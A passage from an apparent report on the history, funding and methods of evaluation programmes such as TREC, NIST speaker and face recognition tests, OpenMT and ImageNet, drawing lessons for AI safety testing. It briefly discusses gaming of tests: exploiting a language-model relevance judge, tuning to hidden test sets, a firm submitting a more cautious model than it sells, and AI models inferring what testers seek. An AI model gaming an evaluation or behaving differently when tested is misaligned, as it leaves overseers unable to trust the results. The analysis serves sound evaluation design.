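Survey respondents valued TREC at $105 million in 2009 prices. Rowe and colleagues raised the total to $153 million by assuming that organisations that did not respond gained as much per dollar of research spending as those that did. They estimated that TREC cost $29 million to run, and researchers spent another $1 million attending the workshops. After discounting at 7% a year, the benefits were 3.35 times the costs based on the survey answers alone and 5.07 times with non-respondents included.

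These ratios are weak evidence. People who valued TREC were more likely to answer, as Rowe and colleagues admit. About 86% of the reported value came from the private sector, which had only 28 respondents. The first figure respondents saw, $7.3 million, may also have influenced their answers, and a company that had never thought about TREC's value might well have settled on a number near it. This is a known problem with such surveys, and the researchers said they could not control for it.

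The study also gives inconsistent costs. Its text puts the total at $41.7 million, but its yearly table adds up to $29 million. Link, Rowe and Wood (2011), three of its four authors, later put public support for search research at about $29 million. Even with the higher figure, the benefits respondents reported would be about 2.5 times the costs before discounting.

The survey respondents' largest claim was that better web search engines let people find things 215% faster in 2009 than in 1999, and that TREC deserved credit for 32% of the improvement. Rowe and colleagues sensibly left this out of the ratios. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told them that TREC had revived search research but had mattered less to web search since the early 2000s, because its collections had not kept up with those of the search companies.

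TREC's funding records are probably more useful than the benefit estimates to anyone planning a long-running evaluation. NIST paid $11.2 million of the total, and DARPA and other government agencies, including the National Security Agency and the CIA, paid $16 million. DARPA provided $485,000 in 2002 and nothing from 2003 to 2008. Total funding fell by about 13% in 2003, but other agencies increased their contributions and TREC continued. When those agencies cut their support from $850,000 to $75,000 in 2009, NIST increased its own and DARPA resumed funding.

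### Fewer staff and less certain funding

NIST had lost about 420 employees by May 2025 through voluntary departures and cuts to probationary staff (Szakal, 2025, *NIST Budget Update*). In late November NIST (2025) was still announcing that TREC would meet at its campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland, but the meeting took place online on 11 and 12 December. Soboroff and Awad mention only an uncertain and challenging calendar, but the long government shutdown that autumn probably contributed.

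Congress gave NIST's laboratories $857.2 million for 2025 and $843.9 million for 2026. For 2027, the administration requested $729.2 million and the House version of the budget provided $725.4 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*), either of which would be a cut of about 14%. The request protects AI research and would raise the budget of NIST's centre for testing commercial AI from $11 million to $28 million. The figures do not show what TREC would get. NIST notified Congress of a reorganisation in April 2026, according to its budget request (NIST, 2026).

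For 2026, NIST planned seven tracks and a November conference in Gaithersburg with a remote option. It also moved two sister programmes, on video and on language processing, back into TREC.

The 2027 call for track proposals is more worrying because NIST says it cannot predict its resources so far ahead. It will try to provide human judging for as many tracks as possible, but every proposal needs a concrete plan for writing questions and judging results without relying on NIST.

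William Hersh, who led TREC's genomics track, obtained a National Science Foundation grant to pay expert judges because the subject was too specialised for NIST's assessors. But if every track has to find its own judges, the committee will tend to get proposals on topics that already have funders. Companies could also end up paying for the judging of tracks in which they compete, which NIST's funding has so far made unnecessary.

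### Human judges or language models

Language models could judge documents much more cheaply than people can, but search researchers disagree about whether they should. The best-known evidence in favour comes from the 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents and then writes an answer from them. Upadhyay and colleagues compared NIST's human judgments with those of UMBRELA, a program that uses a language model to judge relevance. The two sets of judgments produced very similar rankings of the systems across 77 runs from 19 teams, and the researchers concluded that UMBRELA could replace human judges for this purpose.

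Clarke and Dietz (2024) dispute that conclusion in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*. They designed a submission to exploit the automatic judge, and it received an artificially high score. A test that can be exploited this way becomes unreliable once contestants know which judge it will use.

A high overall correlation can also hide errors among the top systems, where they matter most. Seventy-seven runs form 2,926 pairs, and only ten of those pairs are within the top five. If an automatic judge reversed the order of the top five runs but ranked everything else perfectly, it would name the fifth-best system as the winner, yet Kendall's tau, the rank correlation mentioned in section 2, would still be above 0.99.

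*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) raises a circularity problem. If a language model can judge which documents are relevant, a contestant can use the same model to rank its results, and the ranking will match the judgments. A contestant can do this even if the model is too expensive to run as a search engine, by using a cheaper system to find a few dozen candidates and the model only to reorder them.

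Soboroff, who chairs TREC's programme committee, objects that an automatic judge limits what the test can measure. A system that is better than the judge at identifying relevant documents will return some that the judge wrongly rejects, and will lose points for them. He also helped write the 2024 study by Upadhyay and colleagues, so he knows the favourable results for automatic judges.

Supporters of language-model judges can point out that human judges also make mistakes, disagreeing with each other and even with themselves. But Soboroff and Awad note that changing the human judges hardly affects the ranking of systems. It therefore matters a lot whether a judge makes the same errors as the systems being judged. Two people's errors may largely cancel out over many questions, while a language model may share the systems' errors because many of them are built on similar models.

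Some errors of automatic judges seem to be systematic. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that language models tend to rate documents as more relevant than people do. It also acknowledges that the models may have seen TREC's judgments in training, in which case tests on old collections would overstate how well they judge relevance.

Better methods may reduce these problems. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) reports that a model judges relevance better when given a fuller statement of what the searcher wants. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) describes training a separate model for each topic on a human assessor's judgments. A person must still judge some documents for each topic, but the model could extend those judgments to more documents.

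TREC now tests automated judges. In the AutoJudge track, new in 2026, contestants' programs assess submissions from other tracks before NIST's assessors have finished. NIST then ranks the programs by how well they agree with the human judgments. The predictions are blind, as in CASP, so a program cannot do well by reproducing old answers.

For 2027, NIST lets tracks use automatic judging if they explain how they will validate it, but does not accept agreement with past TREC rankings as sufficient evidence. A track that automates judging to save money will therefore probably still need some human judges to check the program.

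## NIST's speech and translation evaluations: tests that depend on one sponsor

NIST has also run long series of tests for speech and translation systems, with US defence agencies closely involved. The Speaker Recognition Evaluations, which test whether a program can recognise a person's voice, began in 1996 and last ran in 2024. The Open Machine Translation evaluations began in 2001 and last ran in 2015. Translation systems were still improving when that series ended, so it probably ended earlier because no sponsor needed it enough.

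### How speech research regained its funding

American research on machine translation and speech recognition nearly stopped in the late 1960s. John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, chaired a committee that in 1966 persuaded the government to stop funding translation research. In a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal, he wrote that most speech researchers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He argued that they spent a lot of money on elaborate systems and learned nothing definite when the systems failed. Liberman judges in *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of a speech recognition pioneer, that the letter did even more damage than the committee's report.

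Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA in 1986 and had to convince sceptics that it would be different. He gave all the research groups the same task, training material and test material, and compared their results using an automatic scoring method that everyone knew in advance. This became known as the common task method. NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, wrote procedures for the early tests, which Pallett sets out in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*.

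The method requires one task, one metric, shared data and a neutral scorer. Organisers may be tempted to give up the shared data, because contestants often do better with their own. In 2019 NIST let entrants in its speaker recognition test train on any data they liked, which made it hard to tell whether a good score came from a better method or a bigger private collection of recordings. After participants raised the problem, NIST brought back a compulsory category in 2021 in which everyone trained on the same data (Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022, *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*).

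Many researchers complained at first that the frequent tests felt like being back in kindergarten. But the tests also made it easier for newcomers to join and gave DARPA evidence of small, steady improvements. Liberman argues that this evidence justified stable funding for several decades, even when the field had no hugely successful product.

An AI safety evaluator could offer a sponsor similar evidence if it tests safeguards, since those can improve from year to year. Tests of dangerous capabilities are harder to justify this way because their rising scores are bad news, and a government that wants its AI industry to grow may not want to pay for bad news every year.

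### Who pays, who collects and who scores

The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), founded in 1992, took on the job of collecting data and securing the right to distribute it. It did so because a lack of shareable data was holding the field back, according to *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022).

The 2021 speaker recognition round involved all three kinds of organisation. Two of the five people who wrote the official account worked at the Department of Defense, and a third worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, whose contribution the department funded. The LDC recruited people outside North America, who phoned friends and family, filmed themselves and supplied selfies. NIST wrote the rules and scored the results. If the sponsor leaves, the LDC has no money for new recordings, and NIST soon runs out of new test material.

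The audio test had about six million trials. The task in each was to determine whether a particular person was speaking in a particular recording. NIST made the trials by pairing recordings from only 182 people, so the results are less certain for other speakers than the number of trials suggests.

As at TREC, the contestants ran their own systems and sent in only the outputs, so NIST had to trust the contestants. This is reasonable when little depends on the result. But in a safety test, a company could submit answers from a more cautious model than the one it sells.

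Sponsors had some say in what NIST tested. Gonzalez-Rodriguez, in *Evaluating Automatic Speaker Recognition systems* (2014), writes that NIST balanced participants' suggestions against its sponsors' priorities when it planned each round. Those priorities could affect the scoring rule as well as the choice of recordings. NIST scores a system by a cost, which after dividing by a constant is

C = P_miss + β × P_fa, where β = (C_fa / C_miss) × (1 − P_target) / P_target.

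P_miss is the share of the wanted person's recordings that the system misses, and P_fa is the share of other people's recordings that it wrongly accepts. C_miss and C_fa are the penalties for the two errors, and P_target is the assumed chance that a recording contains the wanted person.

Before 2010, the rule weighted a miss ten times as heavily as a false alarm and set P_target at 1%, which makes β 9.9. In 2010 NIST weighted the two errors equally and lowered P_target to 0.1%, which raised β to 999. Suppose system A has a 5% miss rate and a 0.05% false-alarm rate, while system B has a 20% miss rate and a 0.01% false-alarm rate. A does better under the old rule, scoring 0.055 to B's 0.201 (lower is better), but B does better under the new one, scoring 0.30 to A's 0.55.

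The 2010 rule suits searching a large archive for one voice, where even a low rate of false alarms would produce far too many recordings to check. Intelligence agencies have an obvious interest in such searches, though NIST may have had other reasons for the change. In 2012, NIST averaged the strict setting with a more lenient one. A sponsor of AI safety tests could influence a ranking in the same way, by arguing over how heavily to penalize each kind of error, without changing any test results.

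### Keeping speaker recognition difficult

NIST's first speaker recognition evaluation, in 1996, involved 10 systems and 4,000 trials, and NIST has held about 20 rounds since, according to *A Brief History of the NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluations* (Greenberg, 2024). As systems improved, NIST made the test harder by adding interviews recorded through several microphones in 2008, background noise in 2012, and recordings of the same person in different languages in 2021. The 2024 round used shorter test recordings, some with several people, according to *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025).

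New recordings are expensive, so NIST also looked for unused material in old collections. *The NIST CTS Speaker Recognition Challenge* (Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) describes a continuous online challenge that NIST started in August 2020. The test used parts of phone calls that earlier evaluations had left out, often the other person's half of the conversation. Nobody had checked who these speakers were, so NIST first labeled them by phone number and caller code, then corrected the labels with a speaker recognition program and a great deal of listening. This saved money, but the program may have shared some errors with the contestants' systems, the same risk as with automatic judges at TREC.

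NIST kept the source of the recordings secret until December 2021 so that teams could not tune their systems to it. However, each team could submit three times a day, and the teams made more than 4,400 valid submissions in about sixteen months. A live leaderboard showed their scores on 30% of the speakers, and a second, which NIST updated occasionally, covered the other 70%. Teams did not know which trials counted towards which leaderboard. This made tuning harder, but they could still use both leaderboards to see which changes had helped.

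Even a test that stays difficult can narrow the research it measures. Gonzalez-Rodriguez observed in 2014 that many entries differed only in small details, because teams had adopted each other's best components. New ideas rarely beat methods that others had refined for years, so researchers had little reason to take risks. Teams also merged into large groups and combined their systems, sometimes tens of them, into single entries too unwieldy for real use. If AI developers spend twenty years improving their scores on one safety test, they may also end up with the same few safeguards and the same weaknesses.

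### Why the translation series stopped

According to NIST's web page *Open Machine Translation Evaluation* (2010), the series began with a DARPA programme called TIDES, and NIST later drove the evaluations itself. The last regular round was in 2012, and a redesigned challenge followed in 2015. The page gives no reason why the series ended. Saturation, competition from other tests and the loss of a sponsor are all possible causes.

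Saturation is the least likely of them. The evaluations used BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with human reference translations. Good human translators choose different words, so even an excellent translation scores well below 1. But the best systems in 2012 still had plenty of room to improve. The best Korean system scored only 0.11, and the best Dari and Farsi systems scored 0.24 and 0.27, according to NIST's *Official Release of Results* (2012).

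Competition probably made the series easier to give up. WMT, an academic translation workshop, already ran similar tests. In 2010 it merged its contest for automatic scoring methods with NIST's so that developers could work on one evaluation instead of two similar ones, according to WMT's *Shared Task*. Still, 22 organisations signed up for NIST's 2012 round, so researchers had not abandoned the series.

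The lack of a committed sponsor best fits the evidence, which is circumstantial. NIST described its open translation tests as a place to try evaluation techniques that it might use in sponsored ones. An agency can easily drop such a side activity when money is short or the sponsored work ends. Speaker recognition kept its defence partners. Lisa Mason of the Department of Defense, for example, co-wrote the official accounts of the 2021 and 2024 rounds. But the translation series continued for years after TIDES, so losing its original sponsor did not end it immediately.

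The future of the speaker recognition series is uncertain too. NIST's *Speaker Recognition* page gives a plan for one round every two years and still lists the next for autumn 2023. That round took place in 2024, and it was still the most recent when the organisers of the Odyssey 2026 speaker recognition conference invited further study of its results in *NIST SRE24 Deeper Analysis*. NIST has lost many staff since then.

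Good attendance and unsolved problems did not guarantee the translation series another round, and a safety evaluation that relies on one sponsor faces the same risk. The harm from losing a sponsor also depends on whether anyone else could take over. Translation researchers still had WMT, which could use public texts. If a government stopped a secret test of biological weapons knowledge, a university workshop could not easily replace it.

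### Progress sets

NIST normally used new texts in each translation round, so, like TREC, it had trouble comparing results across years. In 2008 it therefore added a progress set of Arabic and Chinese texts, which it kept secret and reused in 2009 and 2012.

On the Arabic texts, Raytheon BBN Technologies scored 0.419 in 2008, 0.438 in 2009 and 0.495 in 2012. The University of Amsterdam rose from 0.282 in 2009 to 0.464 in 2012. The University of Southern California's Chinese score fell slightly between 2009 and 2012, from 0.323 to 0.319. Because the texts were the same, easier or harder material cannot explain these changes. NIST wanted to measure each group's own progress, so it published this history only for groups that had taken part before. It warned that comparisons between groups were less reliable.

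NIST did not let participants inspect the texts and reference translations until after the 2012 round. But participants had to run their own systems, so they received the foreign-language texts each time. NIST could withhold the reference translations, but it must have relied largely on participants' honesty to keep the foreign-language texts secret.

The chance that a secret test set has leaked grows with every round. If each round carries an independent 5% risk, the chance of at least one leak over four rounds is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. NIST ended the secrecy deliberately, and in 2013 the LDC published the texts as *NIST 2008-2012 Open Machine Translation (OpenMT) Progress Test Sets*. Other researchers could then use and check them, but NIST could no longer use them as a secret test.

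### Linking one year's scores to the next

Evaluators can also link years as CASP does, by rerunning an old system on the new test. Suppose last year's best system scored 70, and an unchanged copy scores 65 this year. The new test is then about five points harder. If this year's best system scores 72, its real improvement is about seven points, although the best published score rose by only two.

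NIST's 2012 results show how rough this estimate can be. Twelve groups translated both the old Arabic progress set and a new set that NIST had built for that year. On one version of the new set, their BLEU scores (out of 100) were on average 5.3 points lower. But the score of BBN, the strongest group on the old set, fell by 8.6 points, while that of the Harbin Institute of Technology, one of the weakest, fell by only 0.7. An evaluator who reran only one of these two systems would have badly misjudged how much harder the new set was.

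Rerunning several systems of different strengths helps, but errors still build up. If each year's estimate has a standard error of 1.5 points and the errors are independent, the standard error after nine years is 1.5 × √9, or 4.5 points. A progress set avoids this build-up because every system takes the same test.

The old systems also have to remain available. NIST published baseline speaker recognition systems that others could reproduce, and these would suit this purpose. AI companies withdraw old models, so a safety evaluator would need some models whose weights it can store and run itself.

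In TRECVID, NIST's video search evaluation, contestants search a video collection for clips that match a written description. From 2022 to 2025 they searched the same collection with a fixed set of descriptions, called a progress set, as well as new ones each year, according to NIST's *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) 2025*.

Using both fixed and new questions could help organisers detect leaks or excessive tuning. If a new system beats an old one by ten points on the fixed questions but by only two on the new ones, its developers may have tuned it to the fixed set. Video search teams could tune to the fixed set even without the official answers, by watching clips and judging which ones match. To prevent that, an evaluator would have to run the systems itself and never send out the questions.

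## NIST's face recognition tests: data that developers never see

Developers submit face recognition programs to NIST, which runs them on millions of government photographs that the developers never receive. The tests cover two main tasks. In verification, a program compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. In identification, it searches a database for one face, as police do with a collection of mugshots.

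### From FERET to a continuous test

The series grew out of FERET, a DARPA-backed face recognition research programme of the 1990s. *Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics* (Jackson, 2007) gives the early results. With programs set to accept one impostor in a thousand, the only one tested in 1993 wrongly rejected 79% of genuine matches. The rate was down to 54% by 1997 and averaged 20% in 2002.

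Face Recognition Vendor Tests followed in 2000, 2002 and 2006. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2006* lists entries from 22 organisations in 10 countries. The 2006 round was partly a check on the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, a separate project that had given researchers data and aimed to cut errors to a tenth of their 2002 level. NIST used a sequestered test set to tell whether programs had improved in general or only on the data their developers had practised on.

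In 2017 NIST replaced its occasional rounds with a continuous test and promised, in *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017), to update the results as new programs and photographs arrived. The 2018 identification test used 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people, according to Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (2018). By March 2026 developers had submitted more than 350 programs to the verification test, the trade news site Biometric Update reported.

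NIST split the programme in two in 2023. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers verification and identification. The Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers programs that analyse a picture without identifying anyone, for example by estimating age or detecting a passport photo that blends two faces. Biometric Update's *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations* reports that Paravision, a face recognition company, thought the new names could reduce public confusion between the technologies.

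### How a submission works

A developer first signs an agreement and adapts its software to NIST's published programming interface. It then runs the software through a validation package, which checks that the program gives the same output on the developer's machines as on NIST's. Finally, it encrypts the software and sends NIST a download link. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) describes these steps for a video test, which is free to enter.

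Developers submit their software in compiled form, which a computer can run but a person cannot easily read, and NIST does not examine how it works. In its *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), NIST agrees to protect the software as it protects its own confidential information and not to share it without permission. This arrangement keeps both the developer's methods and NIST's photographs secret.

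The agreement also rules out anonymous entries. A company can withdraw without a trace only until NIST receives its software. After that, NIST publishes all the results under the company's name, so the company cannot wait for its score before deciding whether to make it public. This rule would be valuable in AI safety too.

Developers may submit once every four months to each of the main tests, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016).

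NIST mixes genuine and impostor pairs in random order, so a program cannot tell which kind it has received. If a program refuses to process a difficult photograph, NIST scores the comparison as zero similarity. Refusing therefore makes a program less likely to accept an impostor but more likely to reject the right person, so it brings no overall advantage. An AI model is harder to test this way because it can often infer from a question's content what the tester is looking for.

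### Two kinds of error and one threshold

A face recognition program gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold, T. Its two error rates are the counterparts of the false alarms and misses in speaker recognition:

False match rate, FMR(T) = impostor pairs scoring T or more / all impostor pairs

False non-match rate, FNMR(T) = genuine pairs scoring below T / all genuine pairs

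Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so NIST compares systems' miss rates at the same false match rate, by default one in a million for verification. Suppose system A misses 1% of genuine pairs and accepts one impostor pair in 10,000, while system B misses 2% and accepts only one in a million. If A had to raise its threshold until it also accepted only one in a million, it might miss 4%, and B would be the better system. NIST cannot give every system the same threshold, because each developer uses its own scale of scores.

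NIST has to keep each program's threshold the same for everyone when it compares groups of people, as nearly all real systems do. Many academic studies instead adjust the threshold for each group until the false match rates are equal, which hides any difference in those rates. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) report that one of the more accurate programs, at a fixed threshold, had a false match rate of 0.000046 for Polish faces and 0.0024 for Vietnamese faces. At those rates, it would wrongly accept about five impostors per 100,000 attempts in the Polish group and 240 in the Vietnamese group.

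NIST had chosen that threshold to give a false match rate of 0.00003 on randomly paired mugshots. The rates for both groups were higher because this comparison paired impostors with people of the same sex and country of birth. Someone using a stolen passport would also choose one belonging to a person who looks like them. Random pairs therefore understate the risk, just as an AI safety test made up of random user requests would understate the risk from deliberate misuse.

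### The 2019 study of demographic differences

By the late 2010s, people were arguing publicly about whether face recognition was biased. Two much-cited studies from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found that commercial software often misjudged the sex of black women. Grother and colleagues pointed out that this software classified faces and did not recognise individuals. NIST could study recognition directly without setting up a new programme, because it already had recognition software to test and photographs with records of age, sex and either race or country of birth.

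The study tested 189 programs from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. For the international tests, NIST compared 442,019 portraits from immigration applications with 441,517 portraits of other people, from 24 countries in all. Fewer than a million photographs thus produced 195 billion impostor pairs, far more than the three million clean trials that section 1 required for a bound of one in a million. Because each photograph appears in many pairs, the pairs are not independent and provide less evidence than 195 billion separate trials would. An AI evaluator could similarly combine a thousand harmful requests with a thousand ways of disguising them, but the resulting million tests would not be independent either.

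Grother and colleagues found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten, and sometimes by more than a hundred. Rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than three. In the immigration portraits, false matches were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men. In American mugshots, false match rates were highest for American Indians and were also high for African Americans and Asians.

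Several programs developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training photographs matter, although NIST did not investigate causes. In identification, some programs, including one from the French company Idemia, showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups. Others produced more false positives for African American women. Price (2019) noted in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* that a false positive in identification can lead to a false accusation.

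Less than six weeks after NIST released the results, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, published a reply titled "The Critics Were Wrong". The Security Industry Association then cited the reply in the industry's own account of the data (SIA, 2020). The think tank had some support for its argument about the best programs. But most of the programs NIST tested did show differences, and a police force may not have bought one of the best.

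The study did not settle how large a difference is acceptable. Grother and colleagues observed that nobody had formally specified this for any use of biometrics, and NIST is not a regulator. NIST had given developers of verification programs figures for each group since 2017, but they mainly wanted to reduce their overall misses, because those determined their test results. NIST therefore said it planned to report accuracy in a way that would push developers towards equal false match rates. The differences remained seven years later, according to Singal (2026) in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, so publishing a safety problem does not guarantee that companies fix it, even when the results are published repeatedly and name the companies.

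### Who pays, and whose faces

Other government agencies have helped pay for the tests. Several sponsored the 2006 round, and IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, partly funded the 2024 video test. The Department of Homeland Security's biometrics office appears on the title slide of *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations* (Grother, 2025), a talk by the scientist who leads the work.

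Government agencies also use face recognition, and US Customs and Border Protection relies partly on NIST to evaluate its programs, FedScoop reported. Buyers want to know which products work, so they have good reason to keep the tests fair. NIST also avoids taking money from the companies it evaluates. But buyers influence what NIST tests. The 2024 video test included footage from more than 300 metres away and from cameras on raised platforms, conditions that matter far more for surveillance than for unlocking a phone.

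The 2019 photographs came from arrests, visa applications, applications for immigration benefits and border crossings. One privacy objection is that the people in them were photographed because they wanted to enter the country or because police had arrested them, not to help companies improve face recognition, and they were in a poor position to refuse. The objection is stronger for images of abuse. NIST's *Biometric Evaluations Homepage* lists a 2016 test on child exploitation images, and a set named "ChildExp" appears in the 2019 rankings covered by Biometric Update's *Yitu and VisionLabs impress in latest NIST facial recognition test results*.

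Keeping the photographs secret reduces the harm because companies never get copies. Investigators also have a legitimate need to know which program can best identify an abused child. But secrecy makes it hard for people to find out whether NIST holds their picture, and it doesn't address objections to the technology itself. An AI evaluator that built a secret test from real users' conversations would face the same complaints.

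### Tuning, old photographs and real-world use

A developer can submit once every four months and so gets three scores a year on each test, whereas teams in NIST's online speaker recognition challenge could get three a day. The slower pace makes it much harder to tune a program to the hidden data, but over ten years a developer could still submit thirty times and keep whatever changes had helped. This problem was worse in the ImageNet challenge. NIST's main remedy is to bring in new photographs.

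Keeping old test photographs is also useful. NIST tested new age-estimation programs on the same 6.2 million visa photographs it had used in 2014, and most of them beat the best program from that year (Hanaoka, 2025, *FATE*). These photographs work as a progress set, and are more secure than NIST's translation texts, which participants received. But pictures taken before 2014 cannot be used to measure how well a program works on images from newer cameras. Hanaoka expected new collections in 2025, including one of high-resolution images.

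The tests are also becoming saturated. Grother reports that the miss rate at a false match rate of one in a million has fallen from 28% to below 0.2%. NIST can still separate very good programs because its collections are large. On a million genuine pairs, a program with a 0.2% miss rate makes 2,000 errors and one with a 0.1% miss rate makes 1,000, while chance would typically shift that gap by only about 55. Mistakes in the records are a bigger concern than chance at such low error rates. If one in a thousand supposedly genuine pairs shows two different people, a perfect program will appear to miss 0.1%.

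Grother describes a similar limit in searches of mugshots, where accuracy "hits a wall" because some pairs of supposedly different people score as high as genuine matches. He suggests twins as a possible explanation, but outside researchers cannot check this because they have no access to the photographs. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reports that the gaps between companies were narrowing by August 2026. Grother's plans for keeping the tests difficult included larger databases, more faces in profile, and pairs of photographs taken more than twenty years apart.

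Real use differs from the tests. The 2019 study used no surveillance video or internet pictures, and critics said that its results on standard portraits did not carry over to everyday conditions. Grother and colleagues replied that the differences in false matches appeared even in good portraits, and that their border photographs were of lower quality. The criticism matters more for the overall error rates than for the finding of bias.

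NIST's test does not measure how well police officers choose among the candidates a program returns. For some investigations, police set the threshold to zero, so the program always returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps fifty, even if the person they are looking for is not in the database. The programs NIST tests may also be prototypes that no customer can buy.

### Rankings as advertising

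TREC forbids participants from advertising their results, but NIST's face recognition agreement lets companies use theirs if they add that the results "do not constitute an endorsement". Many companies publicize their results. According to Biometric Update's *Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE)*, a page of headlines, ROC claimed the top spot among American developers, while Paravision, also American, claimed the best overall result of any company from the Americas or Europe. The claims may differ because they come from different updates or because the companies weighted the categories differently.

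NIST publishes separate rankings for several kinds of photograph, so many companies can find one in which they did well. A high rank may also mean little in practice, since a program from Iris ID came 112th in one border-photo category with a miss rate of only 1.08%.

Banning such advertising would probably damage the test, though. Companies give NIST their software voluntarily, and good publicity is one of the main things they get in return.

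### The suspension in 2025

In early August 2025 NIST closed FRTE, FATE and its iris recognition tests to new work. Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* attributed the closure to new computing equipment and datasets, and gave 8 September as the reopening date. The tests resumed in September after a break of just over a month, according to Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions*. They have continued since, and in October 2026 NIST set a new minimum verification accuracy for newcomers to the identification test (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*).

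The suspension was therefore planned maintenance, not a loss of funding. NIST could link results from before and after the change of data by running previously submitted programs on the new photographs.

Other NIST programmes have been less stable. Biometric Update reported that NIST's large-scale fingerprint identification test returned in 2025 after a 13-year gap. In 2026 NIST ended its health IT programme after more than twenty years. McCaffrey (2026) announced the closure to users in *NIST Health IT Program Discontinuation Notice*, five days before a reorganisation took effect. The face tests may also depend on very few people, since Grother's closing slide names six.

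### Models too large or too valuable to hand over

A company loses little by giving NIST a compiled face recognition program. Sharing a leading AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, is riskier because anyone who obtains them can run the model without paying to train it. Transferring the file would be fairly easy, since a trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. But running the model takes expensive specialised computers, and a thief could steal the drive. NIST's promise to treat software like its own confidential information would probably not satisfy a company whose model cost billions.

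Evaluators can already use NIST's method on open-weight models, which anyone can download, by running them on their own machines without revealing the questions. The Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, which NIST (2026) launched in July, extends the method to any AI model that a developer is willing to submit. Its first tasks are to analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it does not yet test dangerous capabilities. Outside organisations provide the secret data and in return learn how well the leading models do on a task the organisations care about. This could be a cheap way to renew a test's data, much as CASP gets its structures from laboratories.

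With a closed model, an evaluator usually has to send its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. A promise to delete the records helps, but the evaluator has to trust it, and a cautious evaluator would use each question only once. Alternatively, the evaluator could bring its questions to the developer's data centre, run them on machines cut off from the company's network, and erase everything before leaving. Some chips can also keep data encrypted while they work on it, so that in principle the developer never sees the questions and the evaluator never sees the model's weights, though both sides would have to trust the chip maker.

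The evaluator would also need to know that it tested the system the public uses. NIST's validation package checks that a face recognition program runs correctly, but not that customers will get that version. An AI evaluator could ask the test copy and the public service the same harmless questions and compare the answers. If the company uses separate filters to block dangerous requests, the evaluator would need those as well as the model.

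Even if these technical problems were solved, developers would still need a reason to take part. Face recognition companies want a high rank because customers look at the rankings. A good AI safety score would probably win fewer customers than a high face recognition rank does, and a bad score could attract a regulator's attention. Governments could give developers a reason by buying AI systems only from companies that submit them for testing, although a company with few government customers might still refuse.

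## The ImageNet challenge: a volunteer-run test that ended after eight years

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge ran every year from 2010 to 2017 and tested how well programs could recognise objects in photographs. University researchers organised it without the staff or regular public money that NIST has. In 2012 a neural network won by such a wide margin that by 2014 all the top contestants used similar networks. Few tests have influenced AI research as much, but no organisation was obliged to keep this one going.

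### How the challenge worked

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs in about 22,000 categories. Its makers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the labels. The challenge used 1,000 categories, and contestants received about 1.2 million labelled photographs to train on. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues explain that contestants also received 100,000 test photographs without labels and uploaded their programs' answers to a server.

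The organisers considered running the contestants' software themselves, as NIST does with face recognition, but thought this infeasible for a test of up to 100,000 images. NIST does it with far larger collections, so the obstacle was probably a lack of money and staff.

Each test photograph had one correct label, even if it showed several things, so a picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple. Programs were therefore allowed five guesses per photograph, and a program's top-5 error was the share of photographs on which all five were wrong. The winning error was 28.2% in 2010 and 16.4% in 2012, when the runner-up's was 26.2%. It fell to 6.7% in 2014 and 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

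The challenge had no permanent budget. Russakovsky and colleagues, nine of whom worked at Stanford, thank Stanford, the University of North Carolina, Google and Facebook for sponsoring it. NVIDIA and IBM Cloud provided computing for the 2015 contestants (ImageNet, 2015). Google also entered the challenge, and won the main classification contest in 2014. Sponsoring a contest it also entered created a conflict of interest, as DeepMind's gift did at CASP, but the organisers scored entries automatically against labels that no contestant had, which left little room for favouritism.

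The organisers used the same classification images every year from 2012. This made scores comparable from year to year, but it also gave developers years to tune their programs to the same test. After each contest the server stayed open to researchers, who could submit twice a week. In their 2014 account the organisers wrote that they had "never had a problem with researchers abusing the system".

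### The Baidu submissions

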